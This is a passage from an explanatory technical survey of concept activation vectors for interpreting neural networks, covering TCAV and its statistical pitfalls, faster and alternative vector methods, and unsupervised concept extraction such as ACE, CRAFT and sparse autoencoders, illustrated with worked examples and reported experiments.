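This test suits the difference of means, since the true direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still the right test of what adding a concept does to a layer. It is less informative about concepts that nobody can add to an image without changing something else.

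### Accuracy and speed

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight image networks, using 60 images of each texture or pattern and 60 random photographs. In the last layer before classification, FastCAV was 46 times as fast on average and up to 64 times as fast at most. For the network RegNetY, whose last layer has over a million activations, FastCAV took 6 seconds instead of about 5 minutes. FastCAV is faster because it only adds up the activation vectors, while an SVM adjusts its weights repeatedly.

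They also ran a smaller comparison with more methods, averaging the results over several layers of each network. The table gives the range across the eight networks.

| Method | Held-out accuracy | Average computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 83–97% | 0.005–0.04 |
| SVM | 81–98% | 0.5–5.2 |
| Ridge regression | 82–98% | 0.1–2.2 |
| Logistic regression | 82–96% | 6.5–11.5 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 63–90% | 3.4–54.6 |

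FastCAV loses little or no accuracy compared with an SVM. Ridge regression was more accurate than FastCAV for six of the eight networks, though by four percentage points at most, and ridge regression never took much longer than two seconds. FastCAV's speed therefore matters mainly to researchers who need a great many vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues used it to track dozens of textures as a network trained, with 100 sets of random images after each of 90 rounds.

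Fisher's discriminant should separate the groups best when its assumptions hold, but it was less accurate than FastCAV for seven networks. This is probably because about a hundred images are far too few to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together.

The vectors from FastCAV and SVMs were similar but not interchangeable. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network (angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees). Part of the similarity may arise because the SVMs, like a mean, used most of the examples in large layers. An SVM's vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors, the examples on or inside the margin around the boundary. In the last layers of seven networks, the support vectors included 52–88% of the concept images and 79–100% of the random ones.

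FastCAV sometimes does much worse than its average accuracy suggests. In one layer of a vision transformer, an SVM detected a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with only 55%, little better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the group means are close together compared with the spread of the examples. In the brightness example, which is an extreme case, FastCAV puts its boundary at the overall mean, where neuron 1 is 2.5, and gets two of the four images wrong. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was the better method in most of these cases.

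### Detecting a concept and changing it

Pahde and colleagues recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. Detection is useful in models that first score an image on a list of concepts and then predict its class from the scores. These models need a boundary that separates images with the concept from those without it, and it doesn't matter if the vector also cancels out brightness. The results for FastCAV suggest that the classifier's advantage is often small with only about 60 examples per group.

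The difference of means is better than a classifier's vector for changing a concept, because the classifier's vector can change other things as well. For the same reason, it is better for measuring how the output responds to the concept. One such measure is the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the vector raises the class score.

Pahde and colleagues tested this by making networks less dependent on a misleading cue. They first trained VGG-16 on skin photographs in which timestamps appeared only on images of melanomas, so the network learned to treat timestamps as a sign of cancer. They then trained it further, penalizing the squared dot product between the gradient and the concept vector to discourage the network from responding to changes in that vector's direction.

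When every test image had a timestamp, the original network was right 28% of the time. Correcting it with classifier vectors raised its accuracy to between 30% and 37%, and correcting it with the difference of means raised it to 69%. Accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%.

The advantage was smaller in other tests. For ResNet50, another image classifier, the same test gave 71% with the difference of means and 69% with the best classifier vector. For a vision transformer trained on the hand X-rays, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 62% against 61%. With a real cue, such as a sticking plaster next to the lesion, all the vectors gave similar accuracy, partly because some of the networks hardly relied on the cue.

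### Vectors from boundary pairs and from text

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only the examples near the border between two concepts. The method finds pairs of activations that mark the border, one from each concept, and rescales the difference within each pair to length 1. It then searches for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. In layout A, if the pairs are zebra with cow and tiger with lion, the differences point along (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the vector it finds points along (1, 1).

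Walker compared these boundary vectors with classifier vectors in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. For almost every pair of digits, a small step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more and lowered the original digit's score more than a step along the classifier vector did. Sums of boundary vectors also matched the expected vector more often than sums of classifier vectors did. For example, the vector between 1 and 2 plus the vector between 2 and 3 should resemble the vector between 1 and 3. But finding the pairs takes extra computing time, and a border between two digits is much easier to define than one between "striped" and everything else.

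Other methods replace the labelled images with words. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention two that take a phrase's representation in a model trained to match images with captions and translate it into the activation space of the network being studied.

No translation is necessary in a model that processes both text and images. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 the word "Jupiter" and recorded its activations at one layer. They subtracted the mean activation for 100 other words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge", to remove what all words have in common. The result is a difference of means with a single positive example.

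To test whether such a vector also represented the concept in images, they adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until the activations it produced pointed in the same direction as the vector, and then asked a different model what the picture showed. When told which category to expect, that model recognised more than half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons for vectors from the first layer. Without this hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the search for a picture may have failed even if the vector was good.

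## Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept vector (TCAV)

A CAV that separates striped images from plain ones shows that a layer encodes something about stripes. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to find out whether the network uses this information when it predicts "zebra". TCAV measures whether the output for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of "striped".

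### From gradients to a score

TCAV needs a CAV *v* of length 1, a set of images from one class, and the network's raw output for that class before it converts its outputs into probabilities. Write *h*(*a*) for this output when the chosen layer has activations *a*. The conceptual sensitivity of an image is the rate at which the output changes along the CAV:

*S* = limit of [*h*(*a* + *εv*) − *h*(*a*)] / *ε* as *ε* approaches 0 = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

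Here ∇*h*(*a*) is the gradient of the output.

The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (images of the class with *S* > 0) / (all images of the class)

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the class output is *a*<sub>1</sub>² − 3*a*<sub>2</sub>, and the CAV is (1, 1)/√2. The gradient is (2*a*<sub>1</sub>, −3), so the sensitivity is (2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 3)/√2, which depends on *a*<sub>1</sub> but not on *a*<sub>2</sub>.

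| Image | *a*<sub>1</sub> | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (8, −3) | 3.54 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | (6, −3) | 2.12 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | (4, −3) | 0.71 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | (2, −3) | −0.71 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75.

The score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not its size. The sensitivity for image 1 is five times that for image 3, but each counts as one positive image. If every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they mention using the sizes as an alternative.

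A concept that the network doesn't use gets a TCAV score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the output for every image, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive". In the first section's example, a layer encodes stripes but the network doesn't use them, so the sensitivity to stripes is zero for every image. Schnoor and colleagues point out this problem and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function in their variant, α-TCAV.

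### Testing against random concepts

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against a different batch of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a Bonferroni correction that sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this procedure rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

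The published code works slightly differently. It compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are built from random images instead of concept images, according to Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), who consulted Kim and colleagues for *Best of both worlds*. Li's *Detecting Concepts* also describes this version and recommends at least 10 sets of random images. In Li's example, which uses 50 images per set and the InceptionV3 classifier, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test for "zebra" and "dotted" fails.

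The choice matters because a meaningless vector does not always score close to 0.5. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, explain that the part of the network after the chosen layer becomes closer to linear as that layer gets nearer to the output. If that part is exactly linear, the gradient is the same for every image. Any vector, even a random one, then has positive sensitivity for either all images or none, so its score is 1 or 0. Schrouff and colleagues found that, in practice, irrelevant concepts usually scored close to 0 or 1.

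A t-test assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, so it is a poor fit for scores that cluster at two extremes. Pfau and colleagues applied TCAV to two pairs of concepts and classes that looked unrelated, colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". Using the t-test, they found a significant effect in every layer they tested.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a new CAV on the shuffled labels and repeats this hundreds of times. The *p*-value is the share of these CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. Using this test with their own sensitivity measure, they found no significant effects for either pair after correcting for multiple tests.

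The permutation test alone did not solve the problem. With TCAV's own sensitivities, it still found an effect of texture on "great white shark" in 60% of cases before correction, compared with 13% with Pfau and colleagues' measure. They chose pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, but nobody knows whether the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

### The experiments of Kim and colleagues

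One of the original experiments, which used the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from the first section, had an approximately known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. At a noise level of 30%, for example, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

They used images without captions to check what each network relied on, then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the picture and the caption. For the caption concept, they used images with the caption intact and the other pixels shuffled.

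All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture concept's TCAV score also rose.

The heatmap readers from the first section judged two of these networks, one trained on entirely reliable captions and the other on entirely random ones. For cabs, they thought the network trained on reliable captions relied more on the caption, when it relied more on the picture. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not. But the readers never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have understood those better.

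Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and InceptionV3, where there was no known ground truth to check the results against. Many results were as expected, such as high scores for "red" in the class "fire engine" and for "Siberian husky" in "dogsled". Others suggested bias, such as the high relevance of "female" to "apron". "Arms" was more important to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested. This fits earlier work in which images generated to represent a dumbbell also showed an arm holding it.

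The third application was to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can threaten sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors associate with this grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, however, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm more common at grade 2.

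This was consistent with a known error, in which the model often predicted grade 2 for patients whose correct grade was 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on these aneurysms for grade 1. Too much weight on the aneurysms is a plausible cause of the error, but Kim and colleagues did not change the model to see whether the error went away.

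### What the score measures

A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a very small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra output for 80% of the zebra images. The score doesn't measure how many of the images contain stripes. The gradient describes the effect of adding slightly more of the concept, so a concept can score 1 even if it is absent from most images of the class.

The score also doesn't measure how much the concept matters. Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to recognise the orientation of bars in noisy images. The bars were red or green and horizontal or vertical, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but the layers still encoded it well enough to give significant CAVs. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but because TCAV counts only their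 signs, colour was still significant in two of the three layers.

Finally, the score describes the effect of an extremely small step, and a larger step can have the opposite effect. In the worked example, adding an amount *t* to both neurons changes the output for image 4 by *t*² − *t*, so the output falls if *t* is below 1 and rises if *t* is above 1. With *t* = 2, the output rises for all four images.

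### Taking a larger step

Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with a step of a fixed length. They add a multiple of the CAV to an image's activations, rerun the rest of the network and record the change in the predicted probability of the class. This change is the image's sensitivity, and the score for the class is the share of images whose probability does not fall.

Researchers tested a sensitivity measure on microscope images of lymph nodes. In the training images, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue so that the network would learn to treat high contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of new images by 3%, which is barely visible, and measured how much each prediction changed. A good sensitivity measure should rank the images in the same order as the size of these changes.

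The rank correlation was 0.85 for their method and −0.09 for TCAV's gradients. TCAV did better in other layers, where it put 68–70% of pairs of images in the right order (guessing would give 50%), but their method put 83–91% in the right order. The longer step explains only part of this advantage. In the layer where TCAV did worst, it ordered 45% of pairs correctly, while their method ordered 94% correctly with its usual step and 81% with a step a hundred times shorter.

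Both methods were less successful on pictures of clothes with altered textures, where the longer step succeeded on 64% of pairs and TCAV on 53%. Pfau and colleagues found that changing a texture moved the activations in different directions for different images, so no single vector could describe the change well.

### Integrated gradients along the vector

Schrouff and colleagues also score individual images, but they compare each image with a *baseline* that represents missing information, such as a black picture. They build on integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path. If *a* is the layer's activation vector for the image and *a*′ the one for the baseline, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

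ICS = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × (average sensitivity on the straight line from *a*′ to *a*)

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to the concept along the path from the baseline to the image. An image with no more of the concept than the baseline gets an ICS of zero, however steep the gradient is.

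One option is a baseline that differs from the image only along the CAV, *a*′ = *a* − *λv*. The formula then reduces to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′), the change in output from removing a fixed amount of the concept. Subtracting 1 from both neurons in the worked example gives ICS values of 4, 2, 0 and −2 for the four images. Image 3 counted towards the TCAV score, but removing this much of the concept doesn't change the output for that image.

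In the experiment with coloured bars, the ICS for colour was close to zero. The ICS for orientation was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. Schrouff and colleagues score a class by averaging the ICS over its images instead of counting signs.

The two scores differed for the class "basketball" in an image classifier. The TCAV scores for the ball, jersey, floor and hoop were all 1, while those for people's perceived gender and race were 0.85 and 0.91. By average ICS, the ball mattered most, followed by the hoop, and the values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of meaningless vectors. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the classifier is unbiased.

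The result depends on the baseline, and no baseline suits every case. ICS also needs good CAVs. In Schrouff and colleagues' tests on the bars, cutting the number of training examples per neuron from 30 to 0.1 reduced the gap in a concept's ICS from 45% to 15% between a network that needed the concept and one that didn't. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images helped in larger networks.

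Unlike Kim and colleagues, they tested whether people benefit from concept scores. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time. Those who saw scores for the whole class did no better, at 65%, but those who also saw the ICS values for each picture were right 82% of the time.

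Many of the pictures were unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so the task favoured explanations of single images. On the pictures the classifier got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful, the improvement from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant.

Integrated gradients are also available in standard software. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, uses them in place of the plain gradient.

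### Showing where the concept is

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a heatmap that shows where in an image the network detects the concept. The method averages the difference of means over all positions in the image, which leaves one weight per channel. The weighted sum of the channels' activation maps, with negative values set to zero, is the *concept map*. This map doesn't depend on any class, and users can use it to check that the vector represents what they intended.

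To measure how much the concept contributed to a class, they use integrated gradients to divide the class output among the layer's channels and positions. They keep the positive contributions, multiply them by the channel weights and the concept map, and sum the results. They then average over about 200 images to get a value for the whole class. If a concept appears in only some of the images, they average over those alone, so that its frequency doesn't affect the result.

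In one photograph, an ox that the network had mistaken for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the output for "dalmatian".

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV on the same three classes as Kim and colleagues. Instead of captions, they added small coloured tags with a letter, such as a "T" for taxis, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They tested the networks on images with the wrong tags. Networks trained on more tagged images made more mistakes, and the contributions measured by Visual-TCAV largely followed this shift from relying on objects to relying on tags.

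In all the networks trained on tagged images, TCAV scores stayed high for both objects and tags, even though the relative importance of the two changed. But in the caption experiment, the TCAV score for the picture of a cucumber rose as the networks relied on the picture more. TCAV scores therefore don't always reflect changes in a concept's importance.

Visual-TCAV also attributed almost none of the zebra prediction to the "Z" tag in the network trained entirely on tagged images. This result was surprising but correct, because the network had learned to predict "zebra" whenever the other two tags were missing, with or without a "Z".

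The method keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show that a concept counted against a class. The contributions of different concepts can also overlap, as with "car" and "wheel", so they do not add up to the prediction. De Santis and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, where each position in a layer corresponds to a part of the image. Users have to choose the concepts themselves. Elisha and colleagues instead discover concepts automatically for each class, then build similar maps from differences of means.

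### Concepts and outputs measured on a scale

Some concepts are a matter of degree, such as the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which pathologists look at in breast tissue. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, measured such properties in 300 image patches. They used linear regression to find the vector that best predicts the measurements from the activations of a network that detects tumours, then computed sensitivities along this vector as in TCAV.

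They also proposed a different score for the class:

*Br* = *R*² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains, so a concept that the layer hardly encodes gets a score close to zero. All the scores are divided by the largest absolute value, which puts them between −1 and 1.

A texture measure called contrast made the network more likely to predict a tumour (TCAV score 0.75, *Br* 0.25). Another, called correlation, had a stronger effect in the opposite direction (TCAV score 0.1, *Br* −1). A shape measure that the regression could barely predict had a *p*-value of 0.01 with TCAV but 1.0 with *Br*. Graziani and colleagues introduced *Br* partly because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. However, *Br* would stay the same if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, because the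 mean and the standard deviation would shrink equally. It measures how consistent an effect is relative to its average, so a tiny effect can have a large *Br* if it is consistent.

In other cases, the network's output is a number on a scale rather than a class. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied two systems that grade spoken English tests, where a speaker's gender or first language should not affect the grade. One system, based on the language model BERT, reads only a transcript. The other, based on the speech recognition model Whisper, also processes the audio. Following work by Wei and colleagues from 2021, they compute for each speaker

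1 − cosine similarity of the CAV and the gradient of the grade

and average the results. A value below 1 means that moving towards the concept tends to raise the grade, a value above 1 means that it tends to lower it, and a value of 1 means no effect on average.

The Whisper system encoded the speaker's gender but made little use of it in grading. In the layer where gender was easiest to detect, a classifier identified it with 85% accuracy, and the value for its effect on the grade was 1.02. The accuracy may be somewhat inflated, since Labroo and colleagues measured it on the training set of 1,657 speakers and the layer has 2,048 neurons.

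In the BERT system, the CAV for Dutch speakers had a value of 0.52 in the last layer before the grade, almost as low as the 0.46 for speakers above the beginner levels. This could be a sign of bias towards Dutch speakers, but human examiners also graded them 0.82 points higher on a six-point scale, so the vector may partly represent good English.

The same layer had a value of 1.11 for female speakers, although the examiners gave men and women the same average grade. This is weak evidence of bias against women, because the classifier used to find the vector was only 52% accurate. The layer also has just 20 neurons, and in a space that small, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a fixed gradient is typically about 0.2 or −0.2.

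## Concept vectors found without labels

A researcher has to think of a concept before learning its vector from labelled examples. Someone who never suspects that a network recognises safes by a watermark won't collect watermarked photographs to test it. Other methods first search a layer's activations for a set of useful vectors, and people name the vectors afterwards.

### Rebuilding activations from a set of vectors

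Most of these methods solve the same problem under different constraints, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. The activations of *n* inputs in a layer with *p* neurons form a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns. The goal is to approximate this table as

*A* ≈ *UV*<sup>T</sup>

where the columns of *V* are *k* vectors and each row of *U* lists how much of each vector to add to rebuild one input's activations. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the zebra at (4, 2) has weights of 4 and 2. The methods look for the *U* and *V* with the smallest squared difference between *A* and *UV*<sup>T</sup>, the reconstruction error.

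The constraint determines which vectors a method finds. The table shows what four methods find in layout A, where the zebra is at (4, 2), the tiger at (2, 4), the cow at (3, 0) and the lion at (0, 3). For every method except k-means, only the direction of each vector matters.

| Method | Constraint | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering, two clusters | Each input gets one vector, with a weight of 1 | (3.5, 1), (1, 3.5) |
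| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The vectors are perpendicular | (1, −1), (1, 1) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No weight or vector entry is negative | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Sparse autoencoder, four vectors | At most one vector is active per input | (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) |

Clustering groups the zebra with the cow and the tiger with the lion, so it finds hoofed animals and cats rather than stripes. PCA first picks the direction in which the activations vary most, (1, −1), which also separates hoofed animals from cats. Its second vector, (1, 1), represents stripes. NMF returns the two neuron axes, because the cow and the lion lie on them and non-negative weights can only reach points between the vectors. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) calls the region these weights can reach a concept cone. The sparse autoencoder gives each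 animal its own vector.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the second-to-last layer of three image networks, using ten ImageNet classes. The last column shows how much the vectors changed when computed from different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Weights equal to zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0% | 0.38–0.43 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% | 0.14–0.17 |
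| k-means | 0.66–0.84 | 95% | 0.04–0.08 |

PCA reconstructs the activations most accurately, but it can miss a concept that every image shares. If all the photographs show a dog's head, the head adds no variation for PCA to capture. K-means is the most stable but assigns only one concept to each input. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, since it can describe an image as a sum of several parts.

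### ACE: clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a clustering method called ACE. It has four steps:

1. Take about 50 photographs of one class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to fill the network's input and record its activations at one layer.
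3. Group the activations with k-means and discard segments that are far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each cluster as the examples of one concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier InceptionV3. To test whether the clusters were coherent, 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand.

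Participants found it harder to agree on names. When they described a cluster in one word, on average only a little over half chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

Removing the five clusters with the highest TCAV scores made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. For "basketball", the concept with the highest TCAV score was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. But the ball came first when Schrouff and colleagues ranked basketball concepts by average ICS instead.

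### ICE and CRAFT: non-negative parts

A cluster is a one-way summary, because nobody can turn a list of clusters back into a prediction. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, address this with a method called ICE. They apply NMF to the activations at every position of an image, without cutting it into segments, and keep track of what the vectors leave out:

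*A* = *UV*<sup>T</sup> + remainder

They then feed only the rebuilt activations, *UV*<sup>T</sup>, into the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones. This measures the *completeness* of the concept set, or how well the concepts alone reproduce the network's output. On ResNet50, PCA was the most complete, followed closely by NMF, and clustering was the least complete. With 30 or more concepts per class, the rebuilt activations from NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues also found NMF's vectors easier for people to interpret.

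Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) build on both methods in *CRAFT*. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, including misclassified ones, and take random crops from them. They average each crop's activations over all positions and apply NMF to the averages. People can then work out what each vector represents by looking at the crops with the largest weights for it.

Some vectors still mix several things, because late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class. CRAFT splits such a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the largest weights for it and applying NMF to their activations in an earlier layer.

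To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and computes a *Sobol index* for each concept:

average variance of the output when only this concept's multiplier varies / total variance of the output

If the output is 2*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the multipliers for two concepts, the first concept contributes four times as much variance as the second, so their Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

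In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and explanations of those answers, then predicted its answers for new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

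| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves, where participants had to discover a bias in the classifier. By the last session, participants using CRAFT predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmap. For foxes, where the task was to understand complex errors, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

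In a separate test, people had to find the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts. Other participants were right 61% and 67% of the time, and only their improvement was statistically significant.

### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of reruns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a larger one. Its first layer, the encoder, computes the weights *u* from an activation vector *a*:

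*u* = *σ*(*aW* + *b*)

The function *σ* makes the weights non-negative and sparse. In the TopK variety, it keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies the weights by a learned set of vectors to rebuild *a*. There are usually more of these vectors than neurons, as superposition would require.

SAEs build on decades of work on similar methods, but they scale well because they train in small batches like any other network. Barez and colleagues report that researchers had used them on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

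*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with versions of NMF on four large image networks. For the same number of active vectors, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. But training the same SAE four times with only the random seed changed produced different vectors. When the researchers paired vectors from different runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5 for a TopK SAE on the image network DINOv2.

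They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every vector had turned by 60 degrees. Either way, a researcher who names the vectors from one run can't assume that the next run will contain them.

Archetypal SAEs are designed to be more stable than ordinary SAEs. They require each vector to be a weighted average of real activations or, in a looser version, to stay close to one. In the reported experiments, they were about as stable as older methods such as NMF, and the looser version rebuilt activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

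Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the claim about stability. They point out that all runs of the archetypal SAE started from the same vectors, the centres of k-means clusters, so the runs agreed perfectly before training. They repeated the comparison on Pythia-160m, a small language model, with a different random start for each run. After training on 50 million tokens (words or word fragments), the average cosine distance from a vector in one run to the nearest vector in the other was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the lower figure means the ordinary SAE was more consistent between runs.

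They also found a flaw in the measurement. If a layer's activations have a large mean, vectors that stay close to the data all point partly towards that mean and look similar for that reason alone. The average cosine similarity between different cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2, but it fell to almost zero in both when they subtracted the mean.

Finding the same vectors across runs is evidence about the network only if the method could have found different ones. A method that always returned the neuron axes would give the same vectors every time, whatever the network had learned.

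### Labelled concepts plus a remainder

Concept vectors learned from labels already have names, but they may leave out much of what a network uses. Two methods measure how much.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the last layer of an image classifier. There, the score for a class is the dot product of the activations with a fixed weight vector *w*, plus a constant. They split this vector into labelled concept vectors *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, plus a remainder *r*:

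*w* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*

At each step, the method adds the concept that shortens the remainder most. The coefficients *s* must be positive, because people find it harder to understand a class as the absence of something.

For example, take *w* = (3, 1) and a single concept vector for "striped" that points along (1, 1). The best split is (2, 2) for stripes and (1, −1) for the remainder. The animals in layout A then have these scores:

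| Animal | Class score | From "striped" | From the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Tiger | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Cow | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Lion | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The remainder raises the score for the two hoofed animals and lowers it for the two cats, so the list of concepts may lack "hooves". The size of the remainder depends on how one measures it. Here it is 45% as long as *w*, but it contributes only 2 of the zebra's 14 points.

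Zhou and colleagues used 660 labelled objects and parts to explain networks that recognise places. The labels can reveal dubious evidence, as when VGG16 identified a crosswalk partly through the concept "airplane". For one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, and the labelled concepts together left 46% unexplained. For ResNet50, the unexplained share averaged 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a vast list of concepts might not explain the whole score, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

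*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) splits a network's predictions, rather than its weight vector, into a part explained by human annotations and a remainder. It first trains a simple linear model to predict the network's answer from the annotations, such as whether the image contains a bed or sky. It then adds a small number of unlabelled directions from the network's activations to account for the remainder. The annotations come first because a model with free access to the activations could copy the network's last layer without using the annotations.

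They tested this on a network that recognises places. When it only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, six annotated objects were enough to reproduce 95.7% of its answers. With 16 types of scene, 29 objects reproduced 46.2%, against a ceiling of 78% for a linear model that used all the activations. The 29 objects reproduced 99% of the answers for homes and hotels but 0% for seven other types.

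Adding eight unlabelled directions raised the total to over 75%. Images that strongly activated such directions sometimes had an obvious theme, such as castle-like buildings, which could become a new label. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that these directions can still be very important, so having only a few of them doesn't make a network interpretable.

Concepts can also leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained when the network was designed around them. One bird classifier scores each image on 112 labelled attributes before it chooses a species. The birds' true attributes reproduced only 29.4% of its answers, slightly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. One possible reason is that the neurons trained to represent the attributes also carry other information.

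### What completeness cannot show

A small remainder shows that a set of vectors contains enough information to reproduce the activations or the output, but not that the network itself uses those vectors. In layout A, PCA, NMF and the sparse autoencoder each find a different set, yet all three rebuild the four animals exactly, so completeness can't distinguish between them.

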